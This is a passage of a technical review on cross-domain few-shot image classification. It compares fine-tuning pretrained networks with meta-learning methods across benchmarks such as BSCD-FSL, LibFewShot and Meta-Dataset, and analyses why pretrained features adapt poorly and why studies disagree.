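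Guo and colleagues also replaced the linear head with a nearest-centroid or cosine classifier. With five examples per class, the nearest-centroid classifier was three points more accurate than the linear head on satellite images and about the same on the other three targets. With 50 examples per class, the linear head was more accurate on all four targets, with the largest gap, five points, on skin lesions. They suggest that a single average represents a class poorly once there are enough examples to show its variety.

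A rerun shows how much such differences depend on training details. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) used Guo and colleagues' code with a different batch size and tested on 80% of the images. With 20 examples per class, its frozen backbone scored 88.3% on satellite images, compared with 84.1% in the original study. This was slightly higher than the original study's score from fine-tuning the whole network (87.6%).

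Fine-tuning a backbone can also lower accuracy. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) reports this for FRN, a model that classifies by comparing features, especially on datasets very unlike the pretraining data. The paper attributes the drop to FRN's features easily overfitting to a few examples. The advice to fine-tune more when the domain is further away therefore doesn't hold for every pretrained model.

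### What the 12.8-point gap measures

In the BSCD-FSL study, full fine-tuning averaged 67.2% accuracy over the whole benchmark, 7.4 points more than the best meta-learner, Prototypical Networks, at 59.8%. In the abstract, all meta-learning methods are reported to trail simple fine-tuning "by 12.8% average accuracy". Other work tends to repeat this figure, which is easy to misread as the margin over the best meta-learner.

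The average for all meta-learners is lower because some did very badly. MAML ran out of memory at 50 shots, and its published average of 38.75% results from counting the four missing scores as zero. Over the eight combinations it completed, MAML averaged 58.1%, the same as Prototypical Networks, while full fine-tuning averaged 64.5%.

The benchmark's choice of how many examples to give per class also favours fine-tuning. Averaged over the four targets, fine-tuning leads Prototypical Networks by 6.4 points with either 5 or 20 examples per class and by 9.5 points with 50. The benchmark has no one-shot tests, where fine-tuning has the least data to train on.

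Some meta-learners did worse than a network with random weights in which only a linear head had been trained. Matching Networks did worse in 8 of 12 combinations of target domain and number of examples per class, Relation Networks in 5 and MetaOptNet in 4. Prototypical Networks and MAML never did. Most of the shortfalls are small, and a few are within the margin of error. The largest is 28 points, for Matching Networks on images of crops with 50 examples per class. But their accuracy on crops fell from 76.4% to 58.5% when the number of examples rose from 20 to 50, and it fell by even more on satellite images. More labelled data shouldn't lower accuracy, so a fault in how those models were trained or scaled to 50 shots seems a likelier cause than domain shift.

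The random network is also a stronger baseline than it sounds. It classified 70% of the crop images correctly from five examples per class, presumably because even untrained filters preserve colour and texture.

Guo and colleagues also tested the feature-wise transform, a method designed for cross-domain tasks that rescales and shifts a network's features during training so that they vary more. It had raised accuracy in earlier tests where the training and test tasks came from different collections of natural images. On BSCD-FSL, it lowered the average accuracy of each of the three meta-learners they combined it with by two to four points.

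### Low accuracy is not all domain shift

In the BSCD-FSL results, accuracy is highest on crops, followed by satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays. Guo and colleagues' criteria for similarity to ordinary photographs give the same order, which they take as support for the benchmark's design. However, they didn't compare against networks pretrained on other X-rays or other crops, so the results don't show how much the change of domain reduced accuracy.

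*Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (2022) separately measures how similar each target dataset is to ImageNet and, using only the target data, how hard its few-shot tasks are. Of eight targets, chest X-rays are both the least similar and the hardest. Crops are the easiest, though by this measure they are less similar to ImageNet than satellite images are. Birds are the second most similar but the third hardest. Across the four BSCD-FSL targets, the accuracy ranking matches the difficulty ranking exactly but the similarity ranking only approximately. An X-ray score of 26% may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of reading X-rays as to pretraining on dissimilar images.

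The random network gives a rough way to separate them, because it was tested on the same tasks without pretraining. With five examples per class and a frozen backbone, pretraining on miniImageNet added about 18 points on crops and on satellite images, 6 on skin lesions and 4 on X-rays. So the features do transfer less well to the medical images. But with 50 examples per class, the benefit on X-rays grew to 10 points. The pretrained features seem to contain some useful information about X-rays that five examples per class are too few to pick out.

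Adding more networks trained on natural images helped little. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned five networks, pretrained one each on miniImageNet and on collections of small images, textures, birds and general objects. They then selected useful layers from each network by cross-validation on the support set. Compared with fine-tuning one network, this raised accuracy by 3.5 points on satellite images, 1.3 on crops, 0.7 on skin lesions and 0.2 on X-rays.

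Such comparisons still use networks of this size. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) tests on eight targets with a ResNet-10 pretrained on miniImageNet. Its method uses the queries without changing the backbone's weights. In a separate test with ResNet-18, the method raised five-shot accuracy across domains by 0.7 points on average, and one-shot accuracy by more.

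### Dogs, birds and cars

In *LibFewShot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021; not the Li behind TSA) reimplemented eighteen few-shot methods in one code library. They pretrained ResNet-12 networks on miniImageNet or the larger tieredImageNet and tested them on dog breeds, bird species and car models. The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy for four of the methods, first after pretraining on miniImageNet and then after pretraining on tieredImageNet. MTL (meta-transfer learning) combines ordinary pretraining with training on episodes.

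| Method | Dogs | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.5 → 92.2 | 68.8 → 87.3 | 50.7 → 50.7 |
| Baseline++ | 65.6 → 92.1 | 57.6 → 84.3 | 37.2 → 50.3 |
| Prototypical Networks | 65.8 → 86.7 | 67.7 → 82.5 | 41.5 → 48.5 |
| MTL | 72.1 → 89.4 | 66.4 → 85.5 | 46.8 → 53.9 |

The larger collection raised the baseline's accuracy by 23 points on dogs and 19 on birds, but not at all on cars, plausibly because tieredImageNet has many more animals and little that helps to tell one car model from another. The dog scores need particular caution because the dog photographs come from ImageNet, so some of these tests may hardly involve a new domain.

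Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary pretraining is somewhat better in most cases, most clearly when models trained on miniImageNet are tested on cars. But MTL beats the plain baseline on dogs after training on miniImageNet and on cars after training on tieredImageNet. MTL has its own pretraining stage, which may explain why it transfers better than methods that learn from episodes alone.

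After pretraining on miniImageNet, Baseline++ scores 11 points lower than the plain baseline on birds and 14 points lower on cars. It also lost its lead in Chen and colleagues' bird test. They suggested that making the images of each base class cluster tightly leaves features less able to adapt. So the cosine head, which helped with many candidate classes, can be a disadvantage in a new domain.

### Handwritten characters

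Another experiment by Chen and colleagues gives the clearest result against fine-tuning. They trained four-layer networks on 1,597 Omniglot characters, leaving out the Latin alphabet, and tested them on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and English letters. They inverted the EMNIST images so that both collections showed black characters on white.

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
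| Baseline | 63.94% | 86.00% |
| Baseline++ | 64.74% | 87.31% |
| Prototypical Networks | 70.43% | 87.04% |
| MAML | 72.04% | 88.24% |
| Matching Networks | 72.71% | 87.60% |
| Relation Networks | 75.55% | 88.94% |

With one example per class, the meta-learners lead the baseline by 6 to 12 points. On Omniglot itself their lead was 2 to 4 points, so here the change of dataset lowered the baseline's accuracy more than theirs, the opposite of what happened with birds. With five examples per class, the lead shrinks to 1 to 3 points.

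In the *LibFewShot* results, the baseline pretrained on miniImageNet beat Prototypical Networks in one-shot tasks on all three targets, by 11 points on dogs, 4 on birds and 5 on cars. Having only one example therefore doesn't fully explain fine-tuning's poor one-shot results in the character test, and something more specific to that test must be involved. Chen and colleagues again blame overfitting without data augmentation, as they did for Omniglot itself. The networks were also very small, and the baselines never updated the backbone. The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately, but its results are enough to refute any claim that fine-tuning always loses less accuracy than meta-learning when the domain changes.

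### Comparing the same domain, other domains and no pretraining

The studies above all compare methods after a change of domain. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues instead kept the methods fixed and varied the source of the pretraining data. They used each of eight datasets in turn as the target: music notation, Egyptian hieroglyphs, Greek texts, Chinese-character texts, Omniglot, medical scans and two collections of natural photographs. For each target, they trained Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks on other classes of the same dataset, on each of the other datasets, or only on the support set, with 1, 5 or 10 examples per class.

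Same-domain pretraining added 33.41 points on average and other-domain pretraining added 23.75, but this 9.66-point gap varied widely across datasets. On most of the symbol datasets, same-domain pretraining added 37 to 46 points and clearly beat other-domain pretraining. On the two photograph collections, it added only 10 and 13 points, and other-domain pretraining came within 2 or 3 points of that.

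Each pretrained network was then fine-tuned on 3,000 small practice episodes, with both the support and query images drawn from the same few labelled examples in the support set. This raised accuracy by 1.37 points after same-domain pretraining and by 7.69 points after other-domain pretraining. At face value, fine-tuning recovers about two thirds of the 9.66-point difference.

Fine-tuning helped much more when there were more examples per class. After other-domain pretraining, it raised accuracy by 3.80 points with one example per class, 9.12 with five and 10.15 with ten. After same-domain pretraining, it lowered accuracy by 0.45 points with one example and raised it by 3.19 with ten. The one-shot results may be weak for the same reason as with TSA. When there is only one picture per class, a practice episode has to use it as both support and query. After other-domain pretraining, accuracy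 rose most on the medical scans, by almost 17 points with ten examples.

The average benefit of pretraining on other domains fell from 23.64 points with 5 candidate classes to 10 points with 20. On the photograph collections the benefit became negative, meaning that networks pretrained on other domains, most of them symbols, did worse than networks trained on the support set alone. The average changed partly because the two settings cover different datasets. A 20-way task needs at least 20 test classes, and only five of the eight datasets have that many, so the 20-way average leaves out the music notation, hieroglyphs and medical scans.

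The averages also aren't fully consistent. The overall benefit of 23.75 points is higher than both the 5-way and the 20-way figures, which is impossible if all three weight the results the same way. An appendix gives the average over all pairs of datasets as 20.35 points. The direction of the effect is clear, but the 9.66-point figure could be a few points higher under another weighting.

Accuracy depends about as much on which other domain a network is pretrained on as on whether it is pretrained on the test domain. The best source beat the worst by 11.2 points on average across three pretraining methods. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, replacing same-domain pretraining with another source lowered accuracy by up to 27 points. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues combined several measures of similarity between datasets into a score for choosing a source in advance, and the source it selected typically gave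 accuracy within 1.37 points of the best. They picked the score for its correlation with gains they had already measured, so it may work less well on new datasets. Fine-tuning on the support set reduced the accuracy lost to a poor choice of source but didn't eliminate the loss.

Labels on the source data made almost no difference. One variant treats every unlabelled source image as its own class, using altered copies (rotated, cropped or recoloured) as the support examples and the original as the query. After fine-tuning on the support set, this variant gave an average benefit of 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 with real labels.

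These results come from three older meta-learners that classify by comparing features, so they show how much a related domain helps such networks, not how much it helps an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. The study also rescaled all images to 40 by 40 pixels. Photographs that small lack many of the details that distinguish similar objects, which may be one reason pretraining helped so little on them.

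## Why do pretrained networks adapt badly to unfamiliar tasks?

A pretrained network's features may lack the information an unfamiliar task needs, or contain it but give it too little weight. A handful of labelled examples is often too few to correct either problem. Fine-tuning can also damage useful features, and pretraining on contradictory tasks can leave a poor starting point. Several of these causes can act at once, and few experiments separate them.

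### Information that pretraining discards

A new head receives only the features the backbone computes from an image. If the backbone gives two novel classes the same features, any head will give them the same scores, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

Ordinary pretraining tends to discard differences within a class because its loss depends only on the base-class labels. ImageNet has a single class for all commercial aeroplanes, so a network can reach a very low loss while giving a Boeing 737 and an Airbus A320 almost identical features. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, call this supervision collapse. They found that Prototypical Networks scored about 50% on ImageNet classes left out of training, where guessing would score about 5%. An equivalent classifier trained on those classes reached about 84%, so the photographs contained enough information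 to do much better.

They also looked up the nine nearest neighbours, in feature space, of images from unseen test classes. Only 5% of the neighbours belonged to the same class as the image. Often many of them came from a single wrong training class. For example, a knot was matched with several gila monsters, and a screw with buckeyes. The collapse is only partial, because 5% is still well above chance when neighbours can come from more than 700 training classes as well as the test classes.

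If labels cause the loss, training that doesn't rely on them should reduce it. Doersch and colleagues turned half the training episodes into tasks where every image is its own class and the network must match two altered copies of the same image. With a ResNet-34, this raised accuracy on Omniglot from 49.9% to 68.5% and on traffic signs from 54.4% to 58.1%. Altering the images without changing the task lowered accuracy on almost every collection, so the alterations alone don't explain the gains. The gains also depended on how batch normalisation was done. When it used averages stored during training instead of averages from the support set, accuracy still rose eight points on Omniglot but fell eleven on birds.

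Aircraft gained less than two points, although by this account they should have benefited most. Changing the architecture helped them far more. The CrossTransformer keeps separate features for each region of an image and compares matching regions, such as one aircraft's tail with another's. Without the label-free episodes, it scored 79.7% on aircraft, compared with 51.6% for Prototypical Networks. A network therefore seems to lose much of the information that distinguishes aircraft by averaging its features over the whole image, and not only because the labels are coarse.

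The number of base classes matters too. Luo and colleagues pretrained networks on subsets of ImageNet and found that adding images per class soon stopped helping, while adding classes kept lowering the few-shot error. The error followed an almost perfect power law in the number of classes (the correlation between their logarithms was −0.999). One would expect this if each extra class makes the backbone preserve distinctions it could otherwise drop.

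A distinction missing from the final features may still exist in earlier layers, and fine-tuning the backbone can recover it. In the original Meta-Dataset results, which Doersch and colleagues reprint, fine-tuning beat Prototypical Networks by 16 points on aircraft and 20 on traffic signs but lost by 11 on birds. ImageNet's training classes include 20 kinds of bird and only one class for aircraft, so pretraining had already taught the network to separate birds. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two methods used different backbones.

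### Useful features with too little weight

A pretrained network's features can contain information useful for a new task that still has little effect on the classification. A nearest-centroid classifier adds up differences over all the features, so features with large differences dominate. Pretraining sets the scale of each feature to suit the base classes, and a frozen backbone keeps that scale on every later task.

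*From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two classes and two features. The first feature averages −1 in class A and 1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each class. The second averages −10 in class A and 10 in class B, with a standard deviation of 10. The first feature separates the classes more reliably, because its averages are 3.3 standard deviations apart and the second feature's are only 2 apart, but the second feature has much larger values.

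Suppose the support example for class A has features (−0.9, −2) and the one for class B has (1.1, 3). A query from class A has features (−1, 1). None of the second values is unusual, as each is within about 1.1 standard deviations of its class average. The squared distances from the query are

$$d_A^2=0.1^2+3^2=9.01,\qquad d_B^2=2.1^2+2^2=8.41,$$

so the classifier wrongly chooses B, although the first feature matches A almost exactly. Dividing the second feature by ten changes the squared distances to 0.10 and 4.45, and the classifier then chooses A.

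Over 2,000 random tasks of this kind, Zhang and colleagues measured the following accuracies:

| Features | 1 example per class | 500 examples, nearest-centroid | 500 examples, trained linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 90.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Both | 75.9% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

With one example per class, adding a second, informative feature lowers accuracy by 15 points, because one example is not enough to estimate how much the feature varies within its class. With 500 examples, a trained head can learn this variation and benefits from the second feature. The nearest-centroid classifier still does worse with both features than with the first alone, because it uses only the class averages.

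Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, worked out how much weight each feature should have when a nearest-centroid classifier separates two classes. After rescaling all features to the same average size, the weight that minimises an upper bound on the error is

$$\text{weight}_j\propto\frac{|m_{Aj}-m_{Bj}|}{s_{Aj}+s_{Bj}},$$

where $m_{Aj}$ and $m_{Bj}$ are the averages of feature $j$ in classes A and B, and $s_{Aj}$ and $s_{Bj}$ measure its spread within each class. The quantity on the right is 1.67 for the first feature in the example and 1 for the second.

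They calculated these weights from the full test collections and applied them to 5-shot tasks with two classes, using a Prototypical Network trained on miniImageNet. Average accuracy over ten collections rose from 80.7% to 87.7%. It rose by 2.6 points on miniImageNet's own novel classes and by 13.8 on fungi. These gains show that the frozen features contained much more information than the classifier was using, although the method isn't usable in practice because nobody could calculate such weights from five examples per class. On skin lesions, accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, to 69.1%, so the main problem there is probably something else.

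Luo, Xu and Xu tested a cruder correction that needs no labels. They replaced each feature value $\lambda$ with $1/\ln^{1.3}(1/\lambda+1)$, which turns 0.01 and 0.1 into about 0.14 and 0.32, reducing a tenfold difference to a little over twofold. Across eleven pretrained networks, the correction raised 5-way 5-shot accuracy by an average of 7.5 points on Omniglot and 0.5 on X-rays. It didn't help when the pretraining and test images came from the same collection.

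Some features reduce accuracy whatever weight they are given. Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and removed the least important ones for each 1-shot aircraft task, again using information that a real user would lack. A linear head made the fewest errors with about 110 features, and it did as well with about 1% of the features as with all of them. No fixed selection would work, because more than 85% of the features were among the ten most useful for at least one pair of aircraft types. With a few dozen examples per class, removing features no longer helped a linear head.

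To measure how much a network's emphasis changes between two datasets, Luo, Xu and Xu compared the average share $x_l$ of each feature on the pretraining images with its share $y_l$ on the test images:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{l=1}^{d}\frac{(x_l-y_l)^2}{x_l^2}.$$

For satellite images the result was 1.30, but the network's emphasis was 5.62 away from the ideal weights by the same measure. So the network's features respond to the new images, but much less than the task requires.

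The later study by Luo and colleagues reports an index of task shift that is based on this work but uses a different scale. The index is 0.056 for miniImageNet's novel classes, 0.101 for crops, 0.117 for birds, 0.153 for satellite images, 0.186 for X-rays and 0.205 for skin lesions. It doesn't predict accuracy by itself. Classifiers do worse on X-rays than on skin lesions, which have a higher value, and they do far better on crops than on birds, even though the two values are similar.

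More pretraining data can make the mismatch worse. On most of the collections that Luo and colleagues tested, error kept falling as they added ImageNet images or classes. On Omniglot and skin lesions, it fell at first and then rose, especially for networks pretrained with labels. A small Prototypical Network trained on other Omniglot characters makes almost no errors, so Omniglot isn't inherently hard. Luo and colleagues conclude that as pretraining data increased, the knowledge learned from ImageNet diverged further from what these tasks need. Their tests used a nearest-centroid classifier on frozen features, so they can't show whether the networks pretrained on more data had lost the relevant information or only given it less weight.

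Better ImageNet classifiers also don't always adapt better. Among 36 supervised networks, few-shot error on aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers was lowest for those with an ImageNet error of about 23%, and higher for the more accurate ones. Among 32 networks pretrained without labels, lower ImageNet error went with lower few-shot error across the whole range. This suggests that supervised networks adapt badly partly because they fit ImageNet's labels too closely.

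### Too few examples to relearn the features

Fine-tuning the whole network changes the features, so it can in principle recover lost distinctions and correct the weights. But the right change is hard to find from so few images, because many changes would fit them equally well.

If the fine-tuning steps are large or numerous, the network can overfit, for example by learning to recognise the sea behind the only puffin in the support set. If the steps are small, the features barely change and the network under-adapts. This does little harm on a familiar task, where the features are already suitable, but on an unfamiliar task it leaves the network with unsuitable features.

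Researchers disagree about which risk is greater. Luo, Xu and Xu found that fine-tuning largely removed the wrong emphasis, since their correction no longer helped afterwards. But with few examples, fine-tuning did worse than leaving the backbone frozen. They tested on miniImageNet's own novel classes, whereas the later study tested a ResNet-12 pretrained on miniImageNet on nine other datasets. With five classes and 25 labelled images in total, fine-tuning averaged 74.9%, compared with 67.0% for a nearest-centroid classifier on frozen features. So 25 images can be enough to improve unsuitable features, at least if the learning rates are right.

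Researchers can also adapt the features with old data. Lafargue, Bendou and colleagues (2024), in *Few and Fewer*, consider fine-tuning on a handful of examples ineffective, so they fine-tune the backbone on a relevant part of the base data instead. They run the pretrained classifier on images from the new task or domain, pick the 50 base classes with the highest average probability, and continue training on those classes only. This gave better features for most of the eight target collections they tried. Each base class has plenty of images, so the procedure avoids the shortage of examples, but it can only work if some base classes resemble the target.

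The hardest cases are those where both the images and the distinctions are unfamiliar. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, by Oh, Kim and colleagues, measures the two separately. Similarity depends on the earth mover's distance (EMD), the average distance that images would have to move in feature space to turn one collection's classes into the other's:

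$$\text{Sim}=e^{-0.01\,\text{EMD}},\qquad \text{Diff}=e^{-0.01\,\text{Acc}}.$$

In the difficulty measure, Acc is the 5-way 5-shot accuracy, in percent, of a network trained with labels on 20% of the target collection and tested on the rest. An accuracy of 90% gives a difficulty of 0.41, and an accuracy of 30% gives 0.74. A high difficulty means that the task is hard even for a network pretrained on the right kind of image.

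Oh and colleagues compared a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet images with one pretrained only on unlabelled target images. The second network was trained using SimCLR, a method that learns by matching altered copies of the same image, and it learned from far fewer images.

| Target, 5-way accuracy | ImageNet with labels, 1-shot | Target without labels, 1-shot | ImageNet with labels, 5-shot | Target without labels, 5-shot |
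|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 74.2% | 90.9% | 92.8% | 97.4% |
| Satellite | 66.1% | 70.4% | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| Skin | 31.1% | 34.1% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| X-ray | 22.5% | 21.4% | 25.5% | 25.1% |

On crops and satellite images, the ImageNet network evidently lacked suitable features, which a modest number of target images could supply. On X-rays, neither network did much better than guessing. Oh and colleagues conclude that pretraining on unlabelled target images works better when the target is easy or dissimilar to the source, while pretraining on labelled source images works better when the target is both similar and hard. Pretraining on unlabelled target images isn't an option for someone whose only target images are the support set.

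### Damage from a random head

Even when the pretrained features are good, the gradients that a random head sends into the backbone can make them worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this with a network whose backbone $B$ and head $v$ are both linear, so that its output for input $x$ is $v^\top Bx$. With squared error, the gradient for the backbone is

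$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_i\big(v^\top Bx_i-y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top.$$

For any direction $u$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, $x_i^\top u=0$, so gradient updates leave $Bu$ unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions spanned by the training inputs. The head adjusts to these changed features and may no longer suit the ones that stayed the same.

For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$ and the pretrained backbone computes this sum, so $B=(1,1)$ and the ideal head is $v=1$. The head starts at 0, and the only training input is $(1, 0)$, with output 1. If only the head trains, it reaches 1 and the network is right for every input.

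If both train together, the second entry of $B$ stays at 1, because the training input has a zero there. The first entry, $b$, grows along with $v$. Very small gradient steps keep $v^2-b^2$ at its starting value of −1, and training ends when $vb=1$. Solving the two equations gives

$$v=0.786,\qquad b=1.272.$$

The network now gives the correct output for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it gives 0.786 instead of 1. Training reduced the training error to zero but made a perfect backbone imperfect.

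The remedy is to train the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head reaches 1 and the error falls to zero, so fine-tuning then changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove the same result for larger linear networks with perfect features, apart from some special cases. Stopping early doesn't help if the head starts out random, because the error outside the training directions is above zero at every step.

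Tests of the theory used ten collections where the fine-tuning images differ from the test images. In one, the network learns from sketches and must classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects.

| Average accuracy | Test images like the fine-tuning images | Test images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

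Training the head first also reduced the change in features about twentyfold on one collection of animal photographs. But ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of both kinds of image in that collection by similar amounts, 0.0188 and 0.0167. The linear theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the distinction between changed and unchanged features is much less sharp in a real network.

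This shift differs from the one in a few-shot task. Kumar and colleagues kept the classes the same and changed the images after fine-tuning, whereas in a few-shot task the change comes before fine-tuning, and the support and query images come from the same source. Kumar and colleagues also used training sets of at least 20,000 images, so we can't infer from the seven-point loss what happens with 25 images.

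The mechanism may still matter for few-shot tasks. In the linear model, 25 support images cover at most 25 of thousands of directions, so most of what distinguishes a query image falls outside them, even if it comes from the same source. Kumar and colleagues note that this can cause large errors on ordinary test images when the training set is very small. They also cite earlier comparisons in which training only the head could beat fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all eleven datasets with more than 30 examples per class.

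Distortion does more harm when the original features were worth keeping. The theory assumes that they were, and in the experiments fine-tuning could beat head-only training when the pretrained features were poorer. Distortion therefore probably matters less on skin lesions or X-rays than on tasks that resemble the pretraining data.

### Contradictory pretraining tasks

The sine-wave experiment from the MAML paper shows a failure that occurs without any change of domain. Ordinary pretraining there mixes points from many waves $y=a\sin(x+b)$ without telling the network which wave a point belongs to. For a fixed $x$, the expected squared error of a prediction $f(x)$ is

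$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

The network can only reduce the first term, and the best it can do is predict the average. If the amplitude $a$ and phase $b$ are independent and uniform over their ranges (0.1 to 5 and 0 to $\pi$), that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=\frac{0.1+5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi}\sin(x+b)\,db=2.55\cdot\frac{2\cos x}{\pi}\approx1.62\cos x.$$

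Finn and colleagues don't specify the sign of the phase. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025), which reuses their set-up, writes the wave as $a\sin(x-b)$, which makes the average wave $-1.62\cos x$. With either sign, the average wave describes most tasks poorly. Over the experiment's inputs, from −5 to 5, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of about 4.25, and predicting the average wave only lowers it to about 3.0.

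Fine-tuning has to turn this average into one particular wave using a few points. It failed with five points, even though Finn and colleagues tuned the step size automatically. They attribute the failure to the "often contradictory outputs" of the pretraining tasks, which they say prevented the network from learning a suitable representation. A fixed cosine already minimises the pretraining loss, so pretraining does not encourage features that would make the amplitude or phase easy to change.

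MAML's loss depends on the error after a gradient step, so training has to find starting weights that are easy to adapt. The MAML network kept improving with further steps, although it was trained to perform well after a single step on ten data points.

The same problem appeared when Finn and colleagues trained simulated robots to run. In some of these experiments, each task required running either forward or backward, and a network whose input doesn't indicate the direction can't do both. In some cases, fine-tuning a network pretrained on all the tasks at once worked worse than starting from random weights.

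Ordinary image pretraining mostly avoids this contradiction, because a photograph of a dog has the same label every time. The contradiction would appear if someone pretrained a fixed five-output classifier on episodes that assign the labels at random. Without a support set, the best prediction would then be 20% for every class, whatever the image. The sine wave example is therefore a good argument for meta-learning when the rule changes between tasks, but it doesn't explain why a bird classifier struggles with X-rays.

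### A risk bound for domain shift

Domain adaptation theory offers a way to put several of these factors into one formula. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues adapt one of its bounds to few-shot learning:

$$R_{\text{target}}(\theta)\;\lesssim\;R_{\text{source}}(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{disc}\big(f_\theta(\text{source}),\,f_\theta(\text{target})\big)+\lambda.$$

$R$ is the average loss on the queries of an episode. The discrepancy term measures how much the feature distributions of source and target images differ. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best single predictor on both domains together. Pretraining on similar images should reduce the discrepancy, and fine-tuning on the support set can reduce $\lambda$.

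The formula is a heuristic when the classes differ. In the classical setting, the two domains share the same labels and classifier, so $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error a single classifier can achieve. A few-shot learner instead builds a new classifier for every episode. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues therefore write "$\lesssim$" instead of an exact inequality and acknowledge that such bounds are "not directly formulated for class-disjoint episodic few-shot learning".

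A small discrepancy also does not guarantee success. A backbone that gave every image the same features would reduce the discrepancy to zero but be useless. The discrepancy is also zero if a new task sorts the same bird photographs by whether the bird is flying instead of by species, because the source and target images are identical. Only $\lambda$ then reflects the difficulty, and nobody can calculate it without many labelled examples from the target task.

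## Why do studies disagree about whether fine-tuning or meta-learning is better?

Studies disagree mainly because they compare whole systems and then attribute the result to one part. The backbone, learning rates, tuning effort and images available at test time all vary between studies, and each can affect accuracy more than the choice of method does. Researchers also fine-tune many of the meta-learners at test time, so the two categories overlap.

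### Opposite results on the same image collections

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of the same name. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of its results, fine-tuning overfitted severely when examples were very scarce. The better method still varied by dataset, with fine-tuning beating Prototypical Networks on aircraft and traffic signs but losing to them on birds.

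Lafargue and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a nearest-centroid classifier on frozen features, using eight of the same collections and a ResNet-12 pretrained on 712 ImageNet classes. Their results therefore show whether fine-tuning helps, but not whether it beats a meta-learner. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from fine-tuning on the support set. The tasks in the last column follow Meta-Dataset's own sampling, so the number of classes varies and there are usually many more labelled images.

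| Collection | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | Meta-Dataset sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −3.6 | −1.5 | +5.3 |
| Birds | −19.3 | −19.0 | −14.5 |
| Textures | +0.7 | −3.1 | −6.7 |
| Fungi | −6.6 | −8.3 | −15.1 |
| Omniglot | −3.2 | +3.5 | −4.6 |
| Common objects | −5.4 | −6.2 | −17.0 |
| Traffic signs | −4.7 | +6.2 | +0.8 |
| Flowers | +0.2 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Average | −5.2 | −3.7 | −7.1 |

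Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on six of the eight collections in every setting. Without birds, the five-shot drop in accuracy shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.6. The gains came on aircraft, Omniglot and traffic signs, for which ImageNet has few useful classes. The original Meta-Dataset results showed a similar pattern, so the two studies agree more about where fine-tuning helps than their averages suggest.

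Luo and colleagues found the opposite on average. In the result described earlier, they gained almost eight points by fine-tuning a ResNet-12 on five-shot tasks from these eight collections and Quick Draw.

### Why fine-tuning gained in one study and lost in the other

The pretraining data explains only a little of this. Luo and colleagues pretrained that ResNet-12 on the 64 base classes of miniImageNet, so its frozen features were less accurate than Lafargue and colleagues' (67.0% against 76.1%, on slightly different sets of collections) and had more room to improve. But a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet scored 79.0% with frozen features and still gained 6.0 points from fine-tuning.

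The number of labelled images doesn't explain the disagreement either, since both five-shot tests had 25 per task. The losses Lafargue and colleagues reported were largest under Meta-Dataset sampling, even though its bigger support sets should have favoured fine-tuning.

The tuning differed much more. Lafargue and colleagues trained the head for ten epochs with the backbone frozen, then updated the whole network for 20 steps. They used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout because a search for every task wasn't feasible. Luo and colleagues searched for separate learning rates for the backbone and the head, using validation classes from the target collections where these existed.

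Another result from Lafargue and colleagues suggests that updating the backbone caused the damage. A logistic regression trained on the same frozen features averaged 79.6% at five shots, 3.5 points above the nearest-centroid classifier, so 25 images were enough to train a useful head.

A poor learning rate is the obvious suspect, but neither study ran the other's settings on its own network. Lafargue and colleagues also report that most of the other configurations they tried lowered accuracy. They describe finding good settings for each task without a validation set as "the real bottleneck for this method". (They also cite Luo and colleagues for the view that fine-tuning on a support set is difficult, although that study ranked it first.)

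Both results may well be right for different users. Luo and colleagues measured what fine-tuning can achieve when the user has other labelled classes from the target domain for choosing the settings. A biologist with only 25 photographs has to guess the settings, and the losses Lafargue and colleagues reported show how badly fine-tuning can do when the guess is poor.

### How different backbones made fine-tuning look worse

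Luo and colleagues attribute earlier findings against fine-tuning to two flaws. First, the experiments used the same learning rate for the backbone and the head. Second, the Meta-Dataset paper paired each adaptation method with its own training method, so the methods it compared had different backbones. The TSA and eTT papers, whose methods train small added modules, made this second problem worse by using strong backbones for their own methods but copying the fine-tuning scores from the original benchmark.

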